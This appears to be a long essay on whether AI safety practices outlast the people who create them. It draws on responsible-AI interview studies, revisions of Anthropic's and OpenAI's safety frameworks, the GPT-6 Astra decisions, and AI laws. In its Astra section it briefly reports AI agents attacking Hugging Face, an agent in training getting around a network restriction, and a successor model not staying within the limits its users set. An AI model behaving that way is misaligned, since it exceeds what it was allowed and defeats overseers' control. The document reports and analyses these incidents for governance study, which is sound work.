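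AI systems could also take over some of the maintenance. Astra solved 32 of 41 real faults (78 percent) from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken the company's researchers hours or days to sort out. It could probably have got the six missing CVE-Bench tasks running, and could help a newcomer understand code whose author has left. Letting Astra repair the tests used to decide whether it is safe to release would be unwise. OpenAI could use an older model for that, or have people check the repairs, but those people would need to understand the tests.

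OpenAI's expert-led assessment of Astra illustrates why the specialists who run an evaluation are hard to replace. They supervised the model while it tried to break into a widely used web browser, but were not allowed to give it any ideas. It succeeded after 29 hours. The specialists then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the version people use. They had the model attack that version, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. Without them, the report would have included only the result for the less protected version.

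## How much standing safety staff have inside technology companies

A safety specialist can run a test well and still have no say in what the company does about the result. Her influence depends on whether product teams have to consult her and whether anyone senior will support her when a team wants to launch despite her concerns. AI developers publish little about this. The best evidence comes from interviews with people who do similar work at technology companies. Most of this work is called responsible AI, a broad term that covers fairness, privacy and transparency as well as safety.

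### Volunteers and early advocates

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States, in late 2019. Eleven did responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, and 14 worked on their projects without a team. Of the 15 with official responsible AI roles, seven had moved from other jobs in the same organisation.

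The volunteers often had trouble getting credit for this work in their performance reviews, and some risked their careers by doing it. In several cases, the organisation set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models being prepared for release. Several interviewees thought their own seniority made managers listen to their concerns. One volunteer, a data scientist, had seen ethical problems but struggled to explain them to managers, who didn't welcome scrutiny.

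As with Weber's charismatic leaders, this authority belonged to the person and would not automatically pass to a replacement. Some of the interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, when Rakova and colleagues submitted the paper. The paper does not report what happened to their projects, but some of the work probably stopped because so many people were working alone.

Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure, usually from the press. Staff would ask in meetings what would happen if the investigative news organisation ProPublica found out about a problem. A few organisations had begun to review their systems before anything went wrong, and most interviewees hoped such reviews would one day be compulsory before a release. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held afterwards, several groups also wanted people at many levels to have a veto that nobody could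 override. By 2023 some companies required reviews before a release, but safety and ethics staff still rarely had anything close to a veto.

### From an optional review to a required one

Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had worked across eight companies, five that mainly served businesses and three in social media. One interviewee's ethics team had engineers, designers and product managers but no product of its own. Every other team in the company used AI, so the ethics team had to find products to work on.

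Ethics staff spent much of their time getting to know product teams and giving talks about their own work. Product teams often cooperated because one of their members was interested and had time to spare. One applied scientist's group joined several projects one after another, each at a different stage and with different access to information. Cooperation that depends on one person's interest can end when that person or their contact on the ethics team changes jobs, even if both teams survive.

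The following table condenses what Ahlawat and colleagues found about how practices become established.

| | Organisational practices | Technical practices |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | Reliance on informal relationships; no fixed way of working with product teams | Research that is hard to turn into tools; tools and measures built for a single case |
| Strategies | Choosing problems that allow quick or large results; agreeing formal terms with product teams | Documenting models; building reusable tools that product staff can understand and act on |
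| What success looks like | Set release procedures; required documents; frameworks for deciding what to tackle first | Reusable components in the company's shared systems, widely used across products |

A company could achieve everything in the bottom row and still release the same products.

The release reviews were usually optional at first. One interviewee remembered "banging on virtual doors" to persuade product teams to take part. Meanwhile, the ethics staff worked out how to do the reviews and the product teams got used to them. Then, with leaders' support, the reviews became compulsory. At one company they eventually became a routine check alongside those for privacy, accessibility and security. Attaching a new practice to an existing procedure helps the practice last, because product teams already expect the procedure and somebody already enforces it.

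Ines's test could have developed in the same way. She might have asked the first model's team to let her run it as a favour, found that the third team already expected her, and only then got a vice-president to make the test a condition of release. If she had demanded this at the start, she would have been enforcing a test she was still learning to run.

Technical tools spread differently. Staff typically built a measure for one product, checked that it was useful, and then packaged it for other teams. The most successful tools became part of systems that every engineer already used. One team added a fairness measure to its company's platform for A/B testing, in which engineers try two versions of a product on different users and compare the results. Engineers can see a measure on such a platform beside the business figures without requesting it, so it can easily outlast its author. But the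 interviewee who described the fairness measure added that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Departures in other teams can also harm ethics work. When ethics staff tried to compile records of the models their companies used, they sometimes found that nobody fully understood a model because its developers had left. Even with perfect notes from Ines, Tomas might be unable to interpret a strange result if the engineers who trained the model have left.

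### Why reviews depend on leaders more than tools do

Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that leaders' support matters more for organisational practices than for technical ones. A release review needs cooperation from many teams with different goals, and usually only someone above all of them can require it. The ethics team's own engineers can do most of the work on a new tool, and they need only one willing product team to start with.

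Ines's test contains both kinds of practice. She could write her 300 requests without asking anybody, but she needed a vice-president to make the 3 percent threshold binding. If that vice-president leaves, the test will probably keep running but the threshold will no longer be binding. This prediction goes somewhat beyond the evidence, because Ahlawat and colleagues relied on interviews and did not compare companies that lost a supportive leader with companies that kept one.

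Interviewees at several companies said that the personal backing of particular leaders had brought their teams money and staff. They knew they could easily lose that backing, and one said that such teams' work "can be wiped out overnight". Several interviewees lost their jobs in layoffs, some before the study began and some after their interviews. One company laid off a senior full-time AI ethics employee, then informally asked a volunteer to continue part of the work. That part survived, but it had gone back to being volunteer work, like that of Rakova's volunteers in 2019.

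Ethics staff can lack influence even at companies with clear procedures. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined guidelines and release procedures joined a major project three months before launch and was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." In general, ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them, because measuring doesn't interfere with anyone else's plans. Many had little say in product teams' final decisions.

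Some of the staff thought it right that product managers made the final decision. They saw their job as giving managers good information to weigh against a product's cost and its benefits to users. That is reasonable, because somebody has to consider the whole product. But if Ines thinks her job is to stop dangerous releases and Tomas thinks his is to inform managers, the release gate may not last after he takes over from her.

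Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023) studied technology company staff who raise ethical problems, whom they called ethics entrepreneurs. They found that these staff took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds, and that frequent reorganisations cut them off from the knowledge and relationships they needed. These findings suggest that staff who inherit safety practices are in a weaker position than those who created them. A newcomer has had less time to gain allies and build a reputation, and so has more to lose by delaying somebody else's launch. A reorganisation can put even an experienced employee in the same position by separating them from their allies.

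### What "minimum viable ethics" leaves out

Software companies often release a minimum viable product, a basic version that they improve later. Ahlawat and colleagues use "minimum viable ethics" to mean narrow ethics work that gets done because it serves something the company already wants, such as obeying the law, improving a product or ending a scandal. Legal arguments were the most effective. One interviewee said that a single lawyer who called something a legal requirement could override any amount of disagreement from executives.

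Concerns outside these categories did badly. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a fix made if it would clearly harm the product and ignoring the problem carried no near-term legal risk. Projects that would help small groups of users were also hard to justify, because staff demonstrated their impact by the number of people affected. One team worked on explaining AI systems to users until it moved to legal compliance. A member complained that it now served the company's interests instead of users'.

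Nevertheless, a practice is more likely to survive if it serves the company's interests. A new manager who cares nothing about ethics still has a reason to keep a check that prevents lawsuits. The practices that outlast their founders may therefore be a biased sample of what the founders cared about. If Ines had also worried about something with no legal or commercial consequences, the company would have been much more likely to drop that concern after she left.

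A crisis can temporarily give ethics staff the authority they usually lack. Product teams become more willing to accept changes, some of which last. One engineer's method for distinguishing types of sensitive content during high-risk periods led to a broader project. However, rushed measures can be poor. Before some public demonstrations, one company introduced a list of blocked terms that broke other systems. A practice that begins in a crisis may need a lot of repair before it is worth handing over.

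### Has the work become more established?

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 and finds a shift from improvised work by individual advocates to defined roles and standard procedures. One of its main examples is fairness testing, which checks whether a system treats some groups of people worse than others. In the early studies, developers found bias by chance or discussed it in casual conversation. More recent studies describe established testing procedures and people whose job is to run them.

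Early on, staff mostly documented models on their own initiative, and few employers rewarded it. Rakova's volunteers struggled to get such work into their performance reviews at all. Some recent studies found that companies had begun to count good documentation when assessing certain employees' performance. This is a fairly convincing sign of institutionalisation, because it gives a successor a reason to continue even if they don't share the founder's enthusiasm.

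But support and training have not kept up. More than 120 of the 161 studies reported that companies gave responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development, and more than 120 found that staff lacked expertise or training. In one study, people tried to remove bias by deleting information about sex from the data, which often fails because a model can infer sex from other details. In another, many staff ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding what the measures meant. A company could still cite both as examples of established fairness testing.

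Training therefore affects whether staff still carry out a practice that formally remains in place. Deng and colleagues recommend ongoing training for every role. They also describe research showing that staff learn much of this work on the job, from mentors and peers who may leave. The review also found that such roles often lacked job security and that staff burned out from doing more than their official duties.

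The size of the shift is uncertain because the early and recent studies mostly interviewed different people at different companies. Researchers also often find interviewees through their job titles. As companies create more jobs with "responsible AI" in the title, researchers will find more people with defined roles, even if just as many volunteers are still doing the work elsewhere. Publication also takes time, so a study published in 2023 may describe conditions in 2021.

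Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, and all nine have published studies of the kind it covers. They know the subject well but might be inclined to see progress in it, though they also report plenty of findings that reflect badly on companies. The shift is probably real, because it appears in job descriptions, internal policies and the use of tools as well as in people's stated attitudes. It is much less clear how far it has gone at any particular company.

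### The missing follow-up studies

*Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology*, by Vaast, is one of the few studies to return to its subjects. It draws on 55 interviews with AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. According to Deng and colleagues, 26 practitioners took part in both rounds, and they saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of the work. Because these were the same people, a change in who researchers recruited cannot explain the result.

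Vaast followed people and their views of moral dilemmas rather than a practice. A developer may think in 2023 that her industry takes ethics more seriously, even though the review she used to run has lapsed. To learn this, a researcher would have to go back to the company and speak to whoever has her old job now. If nobody has it, that is the most important finding, and a study that follows only people could easily miss it.

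Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, while only three used contextual inquiry, which involves observing people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. Interviews with current staff over-represent practices that are still in use, because the people who ran discontinued ones have often left. Ahlawat and colleagues partly allowed for this by including people who had done such work in the previous three years. Researchers could now find out what happened to the practices that interviewees named in 2019, if the companies gave them access and the original researchers could share enough detail without identifying anyone.

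### What carries over to tests for catastrophic risk

Most of this research concerns fairness and similar problems in older kinds of AI, such as systems that recommend content or score applicants. Deng and colleagues write that researchers have paid too little attention to generative AI, and name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the developers that need study. Safety staff at these companies may not have the same standing as an ethics team at a social media company had in 2023.

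The difference between measuring a problem and acting on it probably carries over best. Adding a score to a system card is easy for a product team and delaying a launch is hard, whether the score concerns unfair treatment or sabotage. Ahlawat and colleagues suggest counting how often a measure crosses its threshold and somebody approves the change anyway. For the water-plant test, that means counting the waivers. If vice-presidents waived one bad score in five while Ines was there and waive four in five under Tomas, her authority has not passed to him.

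Work on catastrophic risks is in some ways harder to justify than work on fairness, because a fairness team can often point to users whom a product already treats badly. It is also harder to argue that the work improves the product, because a model that could help a saboteur may work well for everyone else. Staff who test for catastrophic risks may depend even more on sympathetic leaders, or on rules that the leaders cannot easily change.

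In other ways, AI safety staff are in a better position than the ethics teams were. The ethics teams had to keep track of many products, and some product teams kept their launch dates secret. An AI developer releases only a few main models, so its safety staff know where they need to be, and a single release gate can protect everything built on a model. Under a safety framework, the company also states in advance how it should respond to a bad result. The ethics staff often had to negotiate the response after the result came in, when the product team had already made its plans and the launch date was approaching.

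## Written safety rules, the laws behind them, and who can change them

A written rule can keep a safety practice going after its author and any sympathetic vice-president have left. It specifies what triggers the procedure, which test staff run, who decides what the result means, and what happens next, so staff don't have to negotiate these before every launch. In Ines's case, a new model triggers the procedure, staff run the 300 requests, a vice-president decides what the result means, and a bad score delays the release. If the rule didn't name the decision-maker, everyone could assume that someone else had approved the launch.

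A rule's strength also depends on who can waive or amend it. A vice-president who waives the 3 percent threshold signs an exception for one launch, and the threshold still applies to the next model. If she can also amend the rule, she can raise the threshold to 10 percent, and many later launches won't need a waiver. Amendments can therefore do more lasting damage than waivers, and they attract less attention if nobody has to publish them.

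### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels loosely modelled on the American government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Each level specified the precautions required for models with certain capabilities. Anthropic placed its models at level 2. Level 3 would cover models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate independently.

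Anthropic (2023) said staff would test a model every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods. In the tests of autonomy, a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and it reached the threshold by passing half the tasks. Anthropic intended the threshold to be low enough that a model reaching it would still need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The effective compute of a model that narrowly missed the threshold could therefore increase fourfold before the next test without the model becoming dangerous.

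Anthropic promised to pause training if a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready. Staff who thought the test was too cautious had to design new tests and revise the policy before they could continue. The board of directors had to approve any revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that Anthropic set up to represent the public interest. These requirements made the pause about as binding as a company can make a rule it wrote for itself.

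The board has kept the power to approve changes proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy in less than three years.

| Version | Date | Changes that matter most for continuity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Pledge to pause; fixed testing intervals and safety margin |
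| 2.0 | October 2024 | Testing interval extended to six months; fixed margin removed; board no longer approves tests in advance |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Level 3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Pledge to pause limited to certain competitive situations; regular risk reports added |
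| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Trust gains powers over outside review; fewer staff see complete reports |

Some of these changes corrected rules that had proved impractical. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) lists four shortfalls from the first year. One round of tests was three days late, and in one subject the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet measure such a margin reliably. Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests and removed the margin. The breaches were small and Anthropic disclosed them voluntarily, but it dealt with three of the four by changing or clarifying the policy. The fourth was that tests left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and there Anthropic said it would improve its practice instead.

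The two changes in the spring of 2025 came shortly before the policy's first serious use, when Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards in May. The original policy required the company to define level 4 tests before training level 3 models. Anthropic dropped that promise in March, arguing that capabilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May it narrowed the security standard, arguing that the main danger was many people misusing an unguarded model, and that a few employees capable of stealing one would add little to that danger. Both arguments are plausible, but new staff who see requirements change just before they take effect may conclude that the next ones are negotiable too.

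### The dropped pledge to pause

Version 3.0 removed the general promise to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons:

- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the end.
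- **Politics.** The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other developers to act. Governments moved slowly and gave more weight to competitiveness and growth.
- **Safeguards that one company cannot provide.** Anthropic cites a report by the research institute RAND, which calls the highest standard of security for AI models "currently not possible" and expects it to need help from the national security community.

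Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The other is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards, and Anthropic's own are weaker. It does not promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival, although commercial pressure to cut corners is likely to be greatest then.

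Mowshowitz (thezvi) reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments by making the change, and that some now considered any such commitment by an AI developer worthless. Semafor cited an executive's explanation to TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

But the pledge already had an exception before February 2026. In 2023, Anthropic wrote that other companies' dangerous models would not excuse dangerous models of its own. By May 2025, a footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival reached a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. This made the pledge weaker than the 2023 version, and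 people could have learned this only by reading the footnotes.

Version 3.0 also added provisions that could help a practice survive. Anthropic promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. It said it would keep its defences against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as they were, and that its filters must be no weaker than the first constitutional classifiers. Mrinank Sharma's team helped create those classifiers, and his successors now have a written standard to maintain. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on most risk reports. But if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals are creating the risk anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report.

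Later versions strengthened one check and weakened another. In April 2026, the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews and to approve the reviewers. In July, Anthropic stopped promising to show complete risk reports to all staff with ordinary clearance. Under the latest *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees will see the complete report and the rest will see one with minimal redactions. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. As a result of the change, fewer people can notice when something important is missing from the redacted version.

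The post of Responsible Scaling Officer fits Weber's advice that authority should belong to an office. The holder approves releases, oversees the resources for the policy and interprets its unclear passages. In October 2024, Jared Kaplan took over the post from Sam McCandlish, so it has survived a change of holder. But both men co-founded the company, and staff would probably have listened to either without the title. A better test would be whether staff complied when a newly hired officer had to delay a launch.

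### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI assigned the technical work and the job of maintaining the framework to the Preparedness team by name. This made it clear who was responsible, but OpenAI would need to rewrite the arrangement if it dissolved the team.

Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of the company, oversees the framework and recommends which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject these recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decisions. A committee with changing members is easier to keep through a reorganisation than a single team. But unless the board intervenes, the final decision belongs to managers who are also responsible for launching products.

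In a summary of its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says that it announced the board committee in May 2024 and that the committee oversees major model releases. This description is general enough that oversight could mean approving each decision beforehand or reading about it afterwards. Approval beforehand gives a safety practice much more protection.

OpenAI's procedure for amendments is also weaker than Anthropic's. The advisory group recommends changes to the framework to the leadership, which therefore appears to approve them, with oversight from the board committee. Anthropic's board approves changes itself. An OpenAI chief executive could apparently raise a threshold without a board vote. The difference may be small, because a chief executive with a cooperative board could change the rules at either company.

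The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of risk. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and while it is still developing a model that reaches Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

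In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so the framework required the company to "halt further development" until it had. OpenAI can end the halt itself by writing the missing standard, and it also judges whether it has met that standard.

The same version lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective."

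Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, told Fortune (2025) that "the race to the bottom is speeding up." His criticism is a little unfair to the provision, which would not let OpenAI simply copy a careless rival. But outsiders can easily check only one of its conditions, that OpenAI acknowledge the change. OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others, probably while under pressure to release a competing model.

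Both companies have therefore made some of their rules depend on what their competitors do. A successor who reads only the rulebook cannot tell how strict the company intends to be, because that also depends on someone's judgement of how dangerous and how careful the competitors are.

### The Astra decisions as a test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to apply its framework to GPT-6 Astra soon after the Financial Times says it broke up the Preparedness team. The main events were:

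- **7 August.** OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls.
- **18 August.** It announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.
- **1 September.** It named Astra its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity, and said that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities.
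- **3 September.** It began releasing the model to selected customers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.
- **Late September.** After an agent in training got around a network restriction, OpenAI paused further work with its most capable models. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that it had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, that model had not reliably stayed within the limits its users set.

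Much of this is what one would expect if the procedure had survived. Staff tested the model against a written threshold, somebody with authority accepted an unwelcome rating, and the company restricted the product and lost time. This happened after Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left and an interim head had taken over. If OpenAI had been ignoring the framework, it could have rated Astra High and released it sooner.

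OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, which makes it hard to tell whether the company was still following its framework. A few weeks later, with journalists and outside investigators watching, OpenAI could hardly claim that its newest model was no great danger in cybersecurity. Even a company that had abandoned its framework might well have paused work and announced a serious rating to protect its reputation.

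As an invented example, suppose an observer initially thinks the procedure is equally likely to have survived or lapsed. If it survived, the chance of a Critical rating and a pause is 95 percent. If it lapsed but the public is watching, the chance is still 80 percent. Seeing the rating and the pause should therefore raise the observer's confidence in survival from 50 percent to only about 54 percent (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80)). If the public were not watching, the chance of both under a lapsed procedure might be only 20 percent, and seeing them would raise confidence to about 83 percent.

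The events do not match the framework perfectly either. OpenAI began the release two days after it announced the rating. The 2025 framework would allow that if the company had by then specified and applied safeguards for Critical models. But outsiders would find it hard to verify a halt that can end before the public learns of the rating. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules after the attack, so the company may have been applying rules it was already revising.

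The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is even harder to attribute to the framework. A model that exceeds its instructions does not clearly fit any of the three categories OpenAI tracks, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The framework does call for safeguards against misaligned models once they are capable enough in those categories, so OpenAI may have acted under that rule. It may also have decided that it could not risk another incident.

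In February 2026, months before the attack, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. The company had been without a head of preparedness for about ten months, and Dylan Scandinaro took the job that same month, so he can hardly have influenced the decision much. A High rating is less burdensome for a developer than a Critical one, and OpenAI may have welcomed the attention it brought to the model's abilities. Even so, this is in some ways better evidence than Astra that the procedure could work without a particular leader, because nobody outside the company was demanding a cautious rating.

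None of these decisions shows what will happen in a few years. The reported break-up was only weeks old in August, and Scandinaro was still at the company. People who remember how a procedure works can keep it going for a while after a reorganisation, so the written framework will matter more when few of them are left.

### What the laws require

Laws may be stronger than company policies because a company cannot amend a law on its own. But most of the new laws draw on those policies. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, describes companies' safety frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

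California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train the largest models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and review it every year. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If a company makes an important change to its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

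If the water-plant test is in the company's published framework, dropping it quietly could break the law. The company can still drop it lawfully by publishing a new framework and giving a reason. SB 53 requires a developer to follow its current framework but largely lets it decide what to promise there.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also written separate documents for legal purposes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both its official framework under the California law and its public summary under the European code. When it published the document in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic keeps a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy.

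There are good reasons for this, since legal definitions differ from place to place and a voluntary policy can be more ambitious. But it probably means the duty to follow a framework covers only the legal document. The practices most worth protecting may be in the voluntary one, where the company can abandon them more easily. The law still partly covers the voluntary document, because SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

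New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to bring it closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. A new state office will oversee developers, who must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. A permanent office could help safety practices last, because its staff can ask why a developer's report omits a risk that the previous year's report covered. Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Its most valuable addition for preserving safety practices would be a compulsory outside audit, which California's law lacks.

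The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring some of the practices themselves. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them fail, and must assess and reduce serious risks. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies for breaches since August 2026.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Signatories must keep a safety framework, report on their models to the Commission's AI Office, make particular people responsible for managing risks and, in most cases, bring in independent evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the Act's duties still apply to it. Under these rules, a developer could drop the water-plant test but could not lawfully stop testing for serious risks altogether.

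| Measure | Safety practice | Disclosure | Audit or responsible officer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developer must follow its own framework | Framework, important changes with reasons, report on each new model | No outside audit; developer must describe its internal governance | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar to California | Framework and incident reports | State office oversees developers | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
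| EU AI Act | Evaluation, adversarial testing and risk reduction required | Technical documents and incident reports to authorities | Commission can examine models itself | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Detailed steps for meeting the Act's duties | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; public summaries | Independent evaluators in most cases; responsibilities assigned to named roles | Voluntary; in use |
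| White House accord | Internal controls | No enforceable duty | Outside auditor and board committee | Signed September 2026; unenforceable |

Legislators can change these laws too. Congress could pass a federal law that overrides the states' rules, and in December 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. But while a company can stop running a test without telling anyone, only a court or a legislature can overturn a state law, and they usually do so in public.

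In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that each company would have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord goes further than California's law on audits, but Trump called it "morally binding", and nobody can enforce it in court. If a chief executive who signed it leaves, the successor can dismiss the auditor without breaking any law.

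The accord could still have some influence. A safety specialist arguing for an audit can point to the chief executive's signature, and journalists can ask whether the auditor has started work. Both are most likely to help while the signatories remain in their jobs and the public remembers what they signed.

### Can companies empty a law of its meaning?

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies help decide what compliance with a law means. She studied the civil rights laws of the 1960s, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers set up equal-opportunity offices, wrote policies and created grievance procedures, and personnel specialists recommended these measures to other companies as protection against lawsuits. In her 2016 book *Working Law*, she described how courts came to accept these measures as evidence of fair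 treatment, often without looking closely at whether they worked.

Her argument resembles Meyer and Rowan's point about safety departments that exist mainly for show, but she added that such displays can eventually change the law. If judges accept a grievance procedure as proof of fairness, an employer has less reason to make the procedure work, and an employee who was treated unfairly finds it harder to win a lawsuit.

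The conditions she described exist in AI safety. "Catastrophic risk" has a legal definition, but nobody has settled what counts as managing it adequately. Developers wrote the first frameworks, and lawmakers then required developers to have them. If a court has to decide whether a developer was careful enough, the developer's lawyers will point out that it had a framework, an advisory group and a system card, as every large developer does.

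Audits can be superficial in the same way. Anthropic promises to commission an outside review about once a year of whether it is complying with its policy, and specifies that the review will cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." An auditor could confirm that Tomas put all 300 requests to every model on time, and would have no reason to mention that the requests had leaked into the training data years ago and that the test no longer measured anything. Anthropic separately plans to have outside experts review its risk reports, which is more promising because they would comment on the reasoning as well.

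Edelman's argument may apply less strongly to AI laws. The civil rights structures developed over decades, whereas the AI laws are very new and judges have had little chance to interpret them. The European Commission can also examine a model directly rather than rely on the developer's paperwork, though it may not have enough capable staff to do this regularly.

Defenders of disclosure can also reply that even a symbolic document makes a practice harder to abandon quietly. Anthropic publishes most revisions of its policy with the changes marked, and critics noticed the weaker pledge as soon as version 3.0 appeared. There was no comparable reaction when OpenAI dropped its Cyber Range from its system cards without explanation, because the company had never published a commitment to keep using it. If California's law had covered the test by name, OpenAI would have had to give a reason.

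That reply is convincing for rules a company wants to drop, but it helps little when a company keeps a rule and stops following it. The framework would stay the same, so the company would have no change to disclose. To detect this, an auditor would need to see waivers and launch dates as well as test results, and to ask the people who run the tests when a bad result last delayed a release.

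## What happens to a practice when outside funding ends

An auditor who checks waivers and launch dates needs a salary. The university groups and non-profits that work on AI safety outside the companies need funding too, and many depend on grants that last only a few years. Nobody seems to have followed a large sample of these groups after their grants ended, but researchers have tracked health programmes in this way. American foundations and government agencies often fund a new health programme for three to five years, then expect the hospital or community that runs it to find the money elsewhere.

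### Health programmes after the grant

*Is Sustainability Possible?* (Scheirer, 2005) reviewed 19 studies, nearly all of them from the United States and Canada. In 14 of the 17 with a usable figure, at least 60 percent of the sites had continued their programmes. But Scheirer counted a programme as continuing if any of its activities remained, and most of the studies relied on reports from the programmes' own staff. The table gives some of the results, which depend a lot on what the researchers counted.

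| Programme | Number studied | Time since funding ended | What counted as continuing | Share continuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer screening | 28 hospitals | 6 months | Any programme activity | 64% |
| Same programme | Same hospitals | 6 months | Number of mammograms, compared with a year earlier | 44% |
| Preventing teenage pregnancy and drug abuse | 6 communities | 1 year | Project still exists | 100% |
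| Same programme | 378 activities | 1 year | Activity still takes place | 32% |
| Varied local health projects | 112 projects | 4.8 years on average | Project still operates | At least 75% |
| Coalitions for children and families | 56 coalitions | 5 years | Coalition still active | 28% of the 18 that researchers could reach |

Most of the hospitals could truthfully say that they still had a screening programme, although the number of women screened had fallen by more than half. For the last row, researchers reached only 18 of the 56 coalitions, and five of those were active. If the 38 they did not reach had all closed, the survival rate was 9 percent. Researchers are less likely to reach a programme by telephone if it has ended, so surveys of this kind probably overstate survival.

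A programme may continue after its grant ends for reasons that have little to do with the grant. Two years after funding ended for a large anti-smoking trial, nine of the 11 communities it had funded still had an organisation working on tobacco control, but so did nine of the 11 comparison communities, which it had never funded. Similarly, a developer's red teaming might be flourishing five years after a donor paid for it only because every large developer now does red teaming.

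Swain and colleagues (2010) studied 49 mental-health care sites that had adopted one of five well-tested practices, such as helping people with severe mental illness find and keep jobs. Two years after the project's support ended, about 80 percent still offered the practice, according mainly to people at the sites. In an eight-year follow-up of the same group, Bond and colleagues (2014) found that slightly less than half still did. Losing about a tenth of the remaining sites each year would produce roughly these figures, so there is no sign that the risk of losing a practice fell after the first two years.

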